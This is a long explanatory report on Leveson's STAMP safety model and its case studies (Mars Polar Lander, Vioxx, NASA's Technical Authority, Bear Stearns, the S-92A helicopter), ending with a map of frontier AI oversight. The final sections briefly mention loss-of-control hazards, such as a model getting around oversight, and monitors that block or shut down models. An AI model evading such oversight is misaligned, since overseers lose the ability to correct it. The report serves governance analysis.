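# Modeling AI governance and regulation as safety control structures

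## Safety as a control problem: the STAMP model and its vocabulary

A safety control structure is the arrangement of people, organisations and machines that keeps a hazardous activity within safe limits. For an airliner, it includes the pilots, the autopilot, the airline, air traffic control and the agencies that certify aircraft. The idea is central to STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson, an aerospace safety engineer at MIT, set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Researchers have since applied STAMP to artificial intelligence. Most recently, they have applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and to the boards, auditors, regulators and legislatures that oversee them.

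STAMP treats an accident as a lapse in control, in which a person or device that was supposed to keep the system within a limit did not. A broken part can cause this, but so can a wrong instruction, a late report or an unenforced rule.

### From chains of failures to control

The older view describes an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone nearby. An engineer who takes this view looks for an event to prevent, perhaps by lining the tank against corrosion or thickening its wall, and estimates how likely each event is. Fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis are both based on this view. Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis starts with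 each part and traces the effects of its failure. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old.

These tools suit machines whose parts wear out at random and independently of one another. Software does not wear out, and it carries out even those instructions that turn out to be dangerous. Leveson also objects that the analyst chooses the chain of events. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to use a radio beacon called Rozo, and a pilot then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the step between the request and the keystroke, each of which completes the chain but places the blame somewhere else. They include a hurried pilot, a chart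 that labelled Rozo with an R, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

Her best-known example is an accident in which, she argues, nothing broke. NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and no signal came back. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) reconstructed the likely sequence. Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, which would tell the flight software to shut down the descent engines. Tests showed that the sensors gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The software stored that signal and cut the engines when it began to act on touchdown signals at a height of 40 metres. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, against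 a planned 2.4. The board had little doubt that this was the cause, although it had no telemetry from the descent and could not exclude others.

Whether a component failed here depends on what one measures it against. In *System Safety*, a lecture at MIT, Leveson traced the gap to the specifications. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was close to the surface, but the software requirements omitted this restriction. The programmers built what their requirements specified. The JPL board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". Both descriptions fit the facts, and under either one the usual remedy of adding spare parts would not have helped, because a second computer running the same program would have cut the engines at the same height.

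A chain-based method did identify the danger of a premature touchdown signal, which is awkward for Leveson's case against the older tools. According to the board's report, JPL had more than fifty senior engineers build a fault tree for the landing in the autumn of 1999, after the loss of a sister spacecraft, and the tree included such a signal. The engineers let the matter go because the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described the software's design and testing in a way that left them with no concerns. They acted on a wrong belief about the software, formed from its builder's account. Unlike a fault tree, the control model has a natural place for that kind of error.

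### One control loop

The lander's descent shows all the parts of a control loop. The *controller* is the flight software, and the *controlled process* is the descent. The controller affects the process through *control actions*, such as firing the engines or shutting them down, and receives *feedback* from the radar and leg sensors. The feedback updates the controller's *process model*, its representation of the process, which determines its next action. The model is a set of stored values in a computer, or a set of beliefs in a person, which engineers usually call a mental model. At 40 metres the lander's process model contained the value "touched down", and shutting off the engines was correct given that value.

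Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, some means of affecting the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out what state the process is in. These conditions apply fairly well to institutions. A regulator with a clear duty and expert staff but no right to demand documents lacks a way to find out the state of the process. If it can demand documents but cannot fine anyone or stop a sale, it lacks the means to affect the process.

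A process model must include the current state of the process, the relationships that must stay true (for example, that a lander's engines run until its legs touch the ground) and how the process can change. The model can be wrong from the start. It can also become wrong because feedback is missing, false or late, or because the controller receives good feedback and does not update the model. Leveson's example of false feedback occurred in several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators sent a command to a valve and their panel indicated that it had moved, but the wiring registered only that power had reached the valve.

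In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that an arrow from a controller to a process shows only that a channel for orders exists, not that the process obeys them. The analyst then asks how an order might be lost, garbled or refused. Leveson and Thomas also distinguish control from other kinds of influence. Control involves a decision made in pursuit of a goal, usually together with authority and supervision. A pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but has no authority over air traffic control, so the declaration counts as feedback.

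### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

An analysis begins with *losses*, the outcomes that stakeholders regard as unacceptable. These can include deaths, injuries, a failed mission, or a leak of secret information, if any stakeholder considers them unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Distinguishing hazards from losses identifies what designers can control. For example, the operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material even though they can't control whether the wind carries it toward a town, so the release is the hazard.

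A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. The analyst usually derives it by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep the minimum separation". Further constraints cover what must happen if the first is violated, such as that somebody must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, because a constraint that required a particular warning device would rule out better designs before anyone had looked for them.

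Safety is a property of the whole system, so constraints apply at that level. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Leveson illustrates this with a chemical reactor in England, whose computer was programmed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all controls as they were. A gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had released a catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer therefore left the water at a trickle, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The missing constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst goes in, so the software must always open the water valve first.

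An *unsafe control action* is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. In this report's own example, the same types apply to a company that decides who may use an AI model.

1. **The controller does not act when it needs to.** The brakes stay off as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing. The company leaves access open to a model that gives real help to criminals.
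2. **The controller takes an action that creates a hazard.** The brakes come on during a normal takeoff. The company shuts out the external testers who would have found a serious flaw.
3. **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The brakes engage well after touchdown. The company restricts access after weeks of misuse.
4. **The action stops too soon or goes on too long.** The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The company lifts its restriction before the repair works.

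The lander's engine shutdown is a clear example of the third type, though an analyst could also file it under the second. Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete, which is true of the ways a single action can go wrong, but an analyst may still overlook the context that makes an action unsafe. For example, braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during takeoff, and an analyst who considers only landings would miss the danger. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to assume the worst case and to record an unsafe action even where a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail.

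### From the legislature to the machine

Most controllers are themselves controlled. A project team at the contractor controlled the flight software, JPL oversaw the contractor, and NASA oversaw JPL. The JPL review board found that the laboratory had saved money by running the project with a small team, and that its line managers had essentially no visibility into the work. Leveson generalises this into a hierarchy in which each level sets constraints on the one below and needs feedback to learn whether they are being met. Her version uses American institutions, and she notes that it needs changes for other countries.

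| Level | What it sends down | What comes back to it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and state legislatures | Laws; the creation and funding of agencies | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
| Regulators, industry and user associations, unions, insurers, courts | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties, case law | Certification data, reports of changes and incidents, whistleblowers |
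| Company management | Safety policy, internal standards, resources | Risk assessments, status and incident reports |
| Project and operations managers | Safety standards, work instructions | Hazard analyses, audit and problem reports |
| Human operators and automated controllers | Commands to the physical process | Sensor readings |

The full diagram has two such ladders side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. At the US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, the group that certifies new aircraft types is separate from the group that supervises airlines. The ladders must be linked. A manufacturer has to tell airlines which operating conditions it assumed in its safety analysis, and airlines have to report what happens in service.

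A higher level does not have to dictate methods. For example, a government standard may require a hazard analysis but leave the designers to carry it out. Leveson says this kind of delegation requires the higher level to state its objectives clearly and get enough feedback to judge the result. She also warns that standards can take years to write or change, so they may lag behind current technology. Lower levels then have to supplement or adapt them.

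Leveson and Thomas use "control" to mean anything that restrains behaviour on purpose, not just orders. Their examples include interlocks, maintenance routines, insurance, courts, culture and self-interest. They add that whoever designs an organisation's incentives partly controls the people who work in it. A bonus tied to a launch date therefore belongs in the diagram, and so does a professional body's standard of good practice. Leveson gives the example of investment banks that became public companies. The people taking the risks had once had a personal stake in long-term profit, which restrained them. When the banks went public, that control disappeared without any regulator repealing a rule, and the risk fell on shareholders, who had only a few weak controls over the people taking it.

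Norms fit the model less neatly than laws do, since nobody issues a norm the way a minister issues an order. They can still be treated as controls, because managers, professions and legislators can deliberately shape norms and incentives, which then restrain people when no order is in force.

### Two methods: STPA and CAST

STAMP itself is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and two methods built on it give analysts steps to follow. One of them, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), is used to anticipate accidents before they happen. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, checks each control action for the four unsafe types, and works out what could cause each unsafe action. An engineer can start STPA while a design is still a sketch, when changes are cheap.

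CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for investigating past losses. The analyst reconstructs the control structure as it stood at the time and asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable given its feedback and beliefs. In a CAST analysis of the Mars Polar Lander loss, the analyst would give as much attention to the fifty engineers and the reassurance they accepted as to the leg sensors.

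The evidence for STPA comes largely from the people who developed it. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others found and many more. Leveson describes an analysis of the US ballistic missile defence system that found so many ways an interceptor could be launched by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component was working as intended. That is a strong result, but a count of scenarios does not show which ones matter most, and STPA does not assign probabilities. Two analysts may also draw the same organisation's control structure differently. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) concede this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* and present their work as one defensible application among several.

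### How the model reached AI governance

Leveson's engineering reached AI policy mainly through Dobbe (2022), whose *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook on AI Governance, drew on seven of her lessons and argued that technical choices about a model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. In March 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) made a similar case in response to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks. Work on frontier AI followed quickly. That June, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) connected STPA to AI companies' existing governance processes. In December, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the method in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to sort the ways people can lose control of AI systems, and in June 2026 Carlucci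 and colleagues applied it to a generic frontier developer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), published in August 2026, models AI governance itself as a hierarchical control structure.

STAMP is attractive partly because the alternatives need data that nobody has. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst wants a record of past ones, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control over AI is zero. In AI policy, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In STAMP, by contrast, every accident involves inadequate control, including accidents in which the AI does exactly what its operators ask.

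The document that most resembles a control structure at a frontier developer is its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish such a document. In STAMP's terms, a safety framework is a control action within the company, because management uses it to constrain the teams that train and release models. It also gives regulators and the public feedback, but only about what the company intends to do.

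Carlucci and colleagues apply this vocabulary to a developer that lets AI agents write code for its own systems. One loss they identify is that humans lose control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. A hazard that could lead to this loss is a mismatch between the safeguards and the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Inverting this hazard gives a constraint that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. To enforce it, someone at the company must know what the model can do while it is in use and have the authority to tighten the safeguards if its capabilities change.

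## Earlier control models of drug regulation, spaceflight and banking

Researchers at MIT drew safety control structures for whole industries and agencies well before anyone drew one for an AI company. Three of their studies are close precedents because they treat overseers as controllers that can hold wrong beliefs and take unsafe actions. The studies cover US drug regulation, a safety authority inside NASA, and an investment bank and its regulators.

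### Vioxx and the regulation of drugs

In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after research linked it to heart attacks. Couturier (2010), in *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP*, put US deaths from the drug at an estimated 27,000 and asked how it had stayed on the market for more than five years. Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, used the case to model the system through which Americans get their medicines.

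They start from two losses: a patient takes a drug that does harm, or a patient goes without a treatment that would have helped. Engineers seldom face this second kind of loss. A missile that stays in its silo hurts nobody, so doing nothing is usually safe. A drug regulator has no such option, since refusing or delaying a good drug also costs lives. The analysis therefore lists three hazards:

- An unsafe drug reaches the public, for example with a label that misstates the conditions for safe use.
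- People take drugs unsafely, in the wrong dose or in a dangerous combination.
- Patients do not get an effective treatment they need, because nobody develops it, approval takes needlessly long, or they cannot afford it.

A regulator that rejected every application would avoid the first hazard and cause the third.

The control structure runs from Congress to the patient. Congress sets the budget and powers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Inside the FDA, the Office of New Drugs reviews applications, and a separate Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology monitors the safety of drugs already on sale. The FDA controls drug companies by approving their products and sending them warning letters. Insurers decide which drugs to pay for, and doctors decide who gets a prescription. Feedback travels in the opposite direction. Patients describe side effects to their doctors, and doctors and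 companies report adverse events to the FDA. The control structure also includes medical journals, researchers, patient groups and shareholders.

For each controller, Leveson and colleagues recorded its duties, the pressures on it, its beliefs and the unsafe actions it might take. A doctor, for instance, must weigh a drug's risks and benefits for each patient. But doctors have little time to read trial data, often hear from sales representatives, and see patients who ask for a drug by name after watching an advertisement. A doctor who believes a drug is safer than it is will prescribe it too freely.

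The researchers then carried out a *gap analysis*, tracing each safety goal to the controllers responsible for it. Every goal had at least one controller, so they found no obvious gaps, but they did find problems in how the controllers worked together. The FDA, the companies and the doctors all had a duty to monitor drugs for adverse events. This overlap is harmless if they share what they learn, but if each relies on the others to do the monitoring, a problem can go unnoticed for some time. They also found that requiring companies to report all adverse events to the FDA partly defeats its own purpose, because it gives companies a reason to avoid running studies that might find some.

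The study used *system dynamics*, a method of modelling how quantities affect one another over time, because a map of who can influence whom does not show how those influences grow or fade. In a *reinforcing loop*, a change causes more change in the same direction. More prescriptions bring in more revenue, the company spends part of it on marketing, and the marketing leads to more prescriptions. In a *balancing loop*, a change has effects that counteract it. More prescriptions mean more patients with side effects, and doctors who hear about the side effects prescribe less. If both loops work, doctors should prescribe the drug only where its benefits outweigh its risks.

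With Vioxx, the balancing loop was too slow to do this. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone acknowledged the first severe side effects, and researchers' data on serious adverse events then took a long time to be published. FDA scientists could not rely on the agency's own database of adverse events, so they used records from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider and insurer, to establish the link with heart disease.

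The FDA's funding created another reinforcing loop. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA user fees that help fund the review of new drugs. According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), this system paid for about half the work of the FDA's drug centre. Leveson and colleagues argue that the Office of New Drugs has an incentive to keep drugs on the market because much of its budget comes from the companies that sell them. The Institute of Medicine also describes pressure from the deadlines that came with the fees, such as completing 90 percent of priority reviews within six months. The FDA had to report to Congress every year on whether it had met them. Safety monitoring after approval had no equivalent targets, so managers had a reason to give it lower priority.

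It is hard to tell whether the fees made drugs more dangerous. In a 2003 government survey, 40 percent of respondents with at least five years at the FDA said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth reviews. According to the Institute of Medicine, the rate of drug withdrawals from the market fell from 4.39 percent in 1985–1988 to 1.56 percent in 1993–1996, after the fees began, then rose to 5.34 percent in 1997–2000. With only 15 withdrawals from 1985 to 2000, chance could explain these changes.

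Congress responded to Vioxx with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Leveson and colleagues added its provisions to their models one component at a time and traced the effects through the system. They concluded that most of the changes would work as intended. The FDA could now change a label without the manufacturer's consent and require further safety studies, and better databases would strengthen the balancing loop by bringing side effects to light sooner. The researchers admit that these results are "not very surprising" and find the weaknesses of the law more interesting:

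- Congress paid for much of the new safety monitoring out of user fees. This gave the surveillance office the same financial reason to avoid recalls that the Office of New Drugs already had. Money from general taxation would have avoided the problem.
- The law gave the FDA a great deal of new work without ensuring that it would have enough money and qualified staff in the long run.
- The surveillance office could still only advise. It could not reverse a decision by the Office of New Drugs.
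- Most of the changes applied to the FDA alone, so the pressures on doctors, journals and companies stayed much as they were.

These conclusions give the direction of each effect but not its size. System dynamics models can produce numbers, but much of the data needed here was proprietary, was never released because of the Vioxx litigation, or did not exist. The researchers tested the parts for which they had data, asked experts from industry, medicine, universities and the FDA to review the rest, and used the models only qualitatively. The results can therefore show a legislator how user fees might cancel out the benefit of a larger safety budget, but not whether the fees would do so.

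### NASA's Independent Technical Authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The investigators concluded that NASA's safety staff had too little independence from the shuttle programme, which paid for their work. In response, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority. The agency's chief engineer gave selected senior engineers, known as technical warrant holders, the power to set technical requirements and to approve or refuse exceptions to them. Their funding and management were separate from those of the programmes they oversaw. Some proposals for governing AI companies include a similar body.

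In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), Dulac, Leveson and colleagues examined what could go wrong with the new authority. They had already built a small model of the years before the Columbia accident. In that model, successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch. Each problem that engineers fix also makes managers more complacent, and safety budgets shrink. An accident may take years to follow, so managers conclude that the cuts did no harm and cut further. Simulated risk rises unnoticed, falls after an accident and then rises again. The researchers concluded that a programme needs its closest safety examination when it seems most successful.

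For the new authority, they defined the hazard as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. They considered four ways the authority could fail. It could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long to decide, or make good decisions that had little effect on the spacecraft. Forbidding something safe counts as a failure because an overcautious authority would lose support, and therefore influence, within NASA.

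Applying these four failures to each part of the organisation produced 250 risks. Most looked important, but NASA could not monitor them all. The team sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and those that standard procedures could handle. It then used a larger simulation to decide which were most worth measuring. About three quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in the simulation, so the team could rank those risks by how strongly each variable responded to changes in the assumptions.

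The simulation combined nine smaller models of factors such as the launch rate, safety staffing, the ageing of the shuttles and the investigation of incidents. The team ran it 200 times, each time randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent above or below their baseline values. The results fell into two patterns.

The authority succeeded in more than 75 percent of the runs. Its effectiveness and credibility rose quickly to their maximum, then declined slowly as people came to regard safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. Risk still stayed low for a long time. In the remaining runs, the authority started well but lacked the staff, money or support to last. Once its credibility fell below a certain point, the decline reinforced itself and accidents became frequent. Managers then put more money into safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost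 too much standing to use it.

The 75 percent is a share of the combinations of assumptions that the team tried, not the odds that the real authority would have succeeded. The dates are even less informative. In the example of a successful run, a serious incident or accident occurs around month 850, about 70 years after the start. The useful result is the shape of the two curves, which look alike at first, so NASA could not have told from early success which one it was on.

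This makes the choice of warning signs important. A *leading indicator* changes early enough for someone to act on it, while a *lagging indicator* changes only after the danger has grown. NASA's engineers could issue waivers, which were formal permissions to fly even though the shuttle did not meet some requirement. In the simulation, waivers were a lagging indicator. They accumulated only when risk was already rising fast, largely because safety staff with more problems than they could handle issued them to keep the shuttle flying.

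The number of problems under investigation was an earlier indicator. At first, the authority's staff can keep up with new problems by working faster. If the number keeps growing, they cut corners, which leads to poorer repairs and further incidents. Eventually the backlog grows faster than they can clear it. This measure works only if people report problems, so Dulac and colleagues recommend combining it with independent sources. They also suggest watching whether the authority can still recruit the best engineers. Employees know which posts carry prestige, so a fall in applicant quality could reveal a loss of influence before any accident does. None of these indicators had yet passed a test in the real organisation.

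The study also found a weakness in the authority's design. Warrant holders were independent of the projects under review, but they relied for much of their information on engineers called trusted agents. These engineers also worked on the projects, so they were still subject to project budgets and deadlines.

NASA did not keep the arrangement long enough to test the forecast. After about a year, a new Administrator began moving technical authority back into the agency's existing engineering departments.

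The group also modelled Constellation, NASA's programme to develop the shuttle's successors. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) drew on interviews with 44 NASA employees. In its simulations, enforcing the schedule very strictly changed the completion time by less than two percent but greatly reduced safety. Giving safety work a higher priority reduced costs, because good safety advice early in the design left engineers with less to redo. Giving the safety organisation more power made the spacecraft much safer and added little time or expense. These results give managers reason to examine a schedule closely, but the figures depend on assumptions about how quickly tired engineers make mistakes and how much rework follows.

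Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, argues that decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs and small leaks, have made little progress. She proposes that each organisation instead identify the assumptions its own safety depends on and check whether they still hold. Her argument supports taking measures from a simulation of one organisation, although a standard list for a whole industry may look more practical.

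Her example is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. Someone turned it off, most likely to save money, and staff raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. A simple check that the refrigeration was running would have exposed the danger. But an indicator helps only if someone acts on it. Auditors had reported many of the plant's defects two years before the release, and Union Carbide did not make sure anyone fixed them.

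### The collapse of Bear Stearns

On 13 March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns told its main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it would be unable to operate normally the next day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion, and that weekend JP Morgan agreed to buy it for $2 a share, a price that later rose to $10. Bear Stearns executives told the official inquiry that they could not have anticipated the collapse, and compared it to an act of God. *Engineering Financial Safety* (Spencer, 2012), a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, treated the collapse as an engineering accident and analysed it with CAST.

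A bank has no engine or valve, so Spencer took the balance sheet as the controlled process. It must satisfy an equation:

Assets = Liabilities + Equity

A bank's equity is what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. If a bank has assets worth $100 and owes $97, its equity is $3, and it becomes insolvent if its assets lose just over 3% of their value. A bank can also fail while its equity is still positive, if its debts fall due before it can sell its assets. These are the first two hazards in the analysis. The other two are that market participants cannot tell what a financial product is worth, and that they cannot tell whether a bank is creditworthy.

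Safety constraints were harder to write for banking than for a machine. Requiring a bank to be able to repay all its debts at all times would keep it solvent but stop it from making a profit. Spencer chose constraints that left banks free to take risks, assuming that a market can regulate itself if its participants have good information. This choice was as much political as technical, because an analyst with less faith in markets would have written stricter constraints and found more violations.

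Spencer grouped the controllers into three and compared their duties with what they believed and did.

| Controller | Safety duties | Mistaken beliefs | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Stay solvent; hold enough ready money for debts as they fall due; inform the market accurately | Credit ratings and asset prices were stable; lenders would go on accepting the same assets as security | Bought too many mortgage-related assets; relied on very short-term loans; had no plan for a run on the bank |
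| Lenders, investors and trading partners | Understand the products they trade; set fair prices | Market conditions would not change suddenly; complex strategies protected them | Bought products they did not fully understand; withdrew money in response to rumours |
| Federal regulators (the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury) | Make sure investors know the risks; monitor links between institutions; protect the economy | Firms would regulate themselves to stay competitive; one firm's failure would hurt only those directly exposed to it | Let investment banks take on the role of commercial banks without equivalent protections; were slow to update balance-sheet rules |

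The analysis identifies several inadequate regulatory controls. Regulators had set no clear limit on how much an investment bank could borrow relative to its equity. They relied on credit ratings from agencies paid by the institutions they rated. They had a duty to monitor the links between institutions, but did not understand how the failure of one firm could spread to others. Commercial banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, but investment banks could not. On 11 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would begin lending to investment banks at the end of the month. In STPA's terms, this was a useful control action that came too late, because Bear Stearns collapsed two days after the announcement.

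The main problem here was that the SEC misjudged what the firm's reserve figure meant, not that reporting was slow. In late January the firm found an accounting error and told the SEC that it had $5 billion less in ready money than it had thought. The SEC then demanded daily reports, which were apparently accurate. On 3 March it inspected the firm's reserves and found no significant issues, and a week later the firm still had $18 billion. That was enough to withstand ordinary market movements but not a general loss of confidence.

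Spencer explains this loss of confidence in terms of the control loop, in which a sensor normally measures a machine's state and a separate actuator carries out orders. For Bear Stearns, the market was both sensor and actuator. The bank learned from falling prices and reluctant lenders that its balance sheet was in trouble. To repair it, the bank had to sell assets to the same people and borrow from them, so any warning clear enough to notice also left it unable to respond, because they were no longer willing to deal with it.

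The loop that controlled the traders was also uneven. A trader could claim credit for a profit at once, but the consequences of a loss passed from shareholders to the executive committee, then to the chief executive and the head of the business unit, before reaching the trader. Spencer recommends that pay reflect gains and losses equally, or that regulators limit pay across the industry. She also recommends a single body to oversee the financial sector and a requirement that banks plan for the loss of any one source of funding.

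The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry, blamed risky mortgage assets, short-term funding, heavy borrowing, weak management, pay that rewarded short-term gains, and inadequate supervision by the SEC. The CAST analysis found most of the same causes, and Spencer concedes that her conclusions are not novel. Her analysis adds an explanation of how the parts of the system interacted, especially the market's double role. But it is seriously limited because she relied on public accounts, with little information about how Bear Stearns ran its business or dealt with its regulators, and because she treated all the regulators as one group. It can therefore list the duties that regulators neglected, but it only weakly supports the call for a single oversight body because it does not trace how the separate agencies failed to coordinate.

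### The Sikorsky S-92A helicopter

A more recent CAST study shows how a regulator's decision can leave pilots with false beliefs. The Sikorsky S-92A is a large helicopter that carries workers to offshore oil platforms. Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas (2025), in *Application of causal analysis based on systems theory (CAST) to regulatory decision-making*, report that 70 percent of these helicopters do this work, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never certified the model for raised landing decks. The FAA allows the flights through exemptions. When the researchers asked more than 50 S-92A pilots whether their helicopter was approved for such decks, all of them said yes. The flight manual contains procedures for landing on these decks, but in a part that the FAA did not certify, and nothing in that part makes clear that it is uncertified.

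The FAA team that grants exemptions often requires operators to train their pilots appropriately, but has little guidance on what the training should contain. The engine reliability figures have a similar weakness. Sikorsky publishes a worldwide rate of 0.6 in-flight engine shutdowns per 100,000 flight hours, but the rate is more than twice as high in some countries with long experience of offshore flying. Veras Neto and colleagues recommend that regulators regularly audit the figures on which they based a certificate. They analysed a hypothetical accident based on a real engine failure that ended safely on a runway, so their analysis can show that the false belief exists but not that it has caused a crash.

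### Recurring findings and where AI differs

In all four studies, overseers depended on information from people with a stake in its content. Drug companies sponsored the trials of their own products, banks paid for credit ratings, NASA's trusted agents worked on the projects they helped to check, and Sikorsky supplied the shutdown rate for its own helicopter. Oversight bodies also carried out their formal responsibilities poorly because they lacked staff, guidance or the power to overrule anyone. *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), an MIT technical report by Thomas, Kim and colleagues, found similar problems at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where feedback was unused or delayed, resources were limited and oversight was inadequate.

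Some of this agreement comes from the method, since people who look for faulty feedback and mistaken beliefs tend to find them. The same small circle of researchers also produced all of these studies. But two inquiries that did not use STAMP reached some of the same conclusions. The Institute of Medicine found that user fees distorted priorities at the FDA, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the SEC supervised Bear Stearns poorly.

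Frontier AI differs from these cases in ways that affect how much of the analysis carries over. A drug company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, whereas California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish its safety framework but not to wait for approval. A pill's composition also stays the same after approval, while a developer can update an AI model or connect it to new tools after release, so an evaluation may soon no longer describe the current system. Bear Stearns's balance sheet was similar in this respect, since it could look sound at an inspection and collapse ten days later.

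The studies of Vioxx and Bear Stearns began with a known loss, so the researchers knew which controls to examine. Anyone modeling catastrophic risks from AI has no such loss to work back from, and is closer to the position of the team that studied NASA's new authority. That team listed 250 ways the authority could go wrong and suggested what to watch, but it needed a simulation to decide which ones mattered most.

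## Who controls what in frontier AI development

Any search for failures in the oversight of frontier AI has to start by identifying the overseers, what each can order, and what each can see. The table below adapts Leveson's hierarchy for regulated industries. It adds a row for AI models because developers now use models to control other models, and it puts investors beside boards because both influence a company's executives from above.

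| Level | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and courts | Set developers' legal duties; settle disputes about them | Statutes; agency powers and budgets; rulings and penalties | Published safety frameworks, hearings, evidence in lawsuits |
| Regulators and government testing institutes | Check that developers meet their duties; measure what models can do | Demands for information; orders and fines where the law allows them | Incident reports, risk summaries, test results |
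| Investors and boards | Fund the company; oversee its executives | Terms of funding; hiring and firing the chief executive; a veto over releases where the board has one | Management reports, financial results, safety briefings |
| Executives | Decide what to train, use and sell | Budgets, schedules, approvals, pauses | Safety recommendations, evaluation results, sales figures |
| Safety teams and outside evaluators | Find dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Test requirements; stopping a model where executives have delegated that power | Test results, monitoring alerts, reports from staff |
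| Engineers and automated monitors | Keep each model within its permissions | Instructions, permissions, code review, blocking an action, shutting a model down | The model's outputs, its written reasoning, records of the tools it used |
| Models | Carry out tasks within set limits | Writing code, running commands, reviewing other models' work | Instructions, error messages, results of tests |

### From the law to the model

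The legal duties at the top of the map are recent. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a safety framework. According to Carlucci and colleagues, developers must also manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and summarise those risks every quarter. They must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and protect employees who raise concerns. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models require developers to evaluate and reduce similar risks.

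These laws bind companies, which then have to decide who carries them out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, assigns the Californian duties to one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and the European duties to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's board also oversees risk for EU purposes. A legal entity can be fined, but people have to do its work, such as reading test reports, so an analyst still has to identify who acts for each entity.

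Regulators receive much of the reporting that these laws require. Their power to act on it varies by jurisdiction, and several regulators may oversee the same developer. In STAMP's terms, a government testing institute that can examine a model but cannot delay its release gives feedback to whoever can delay it.

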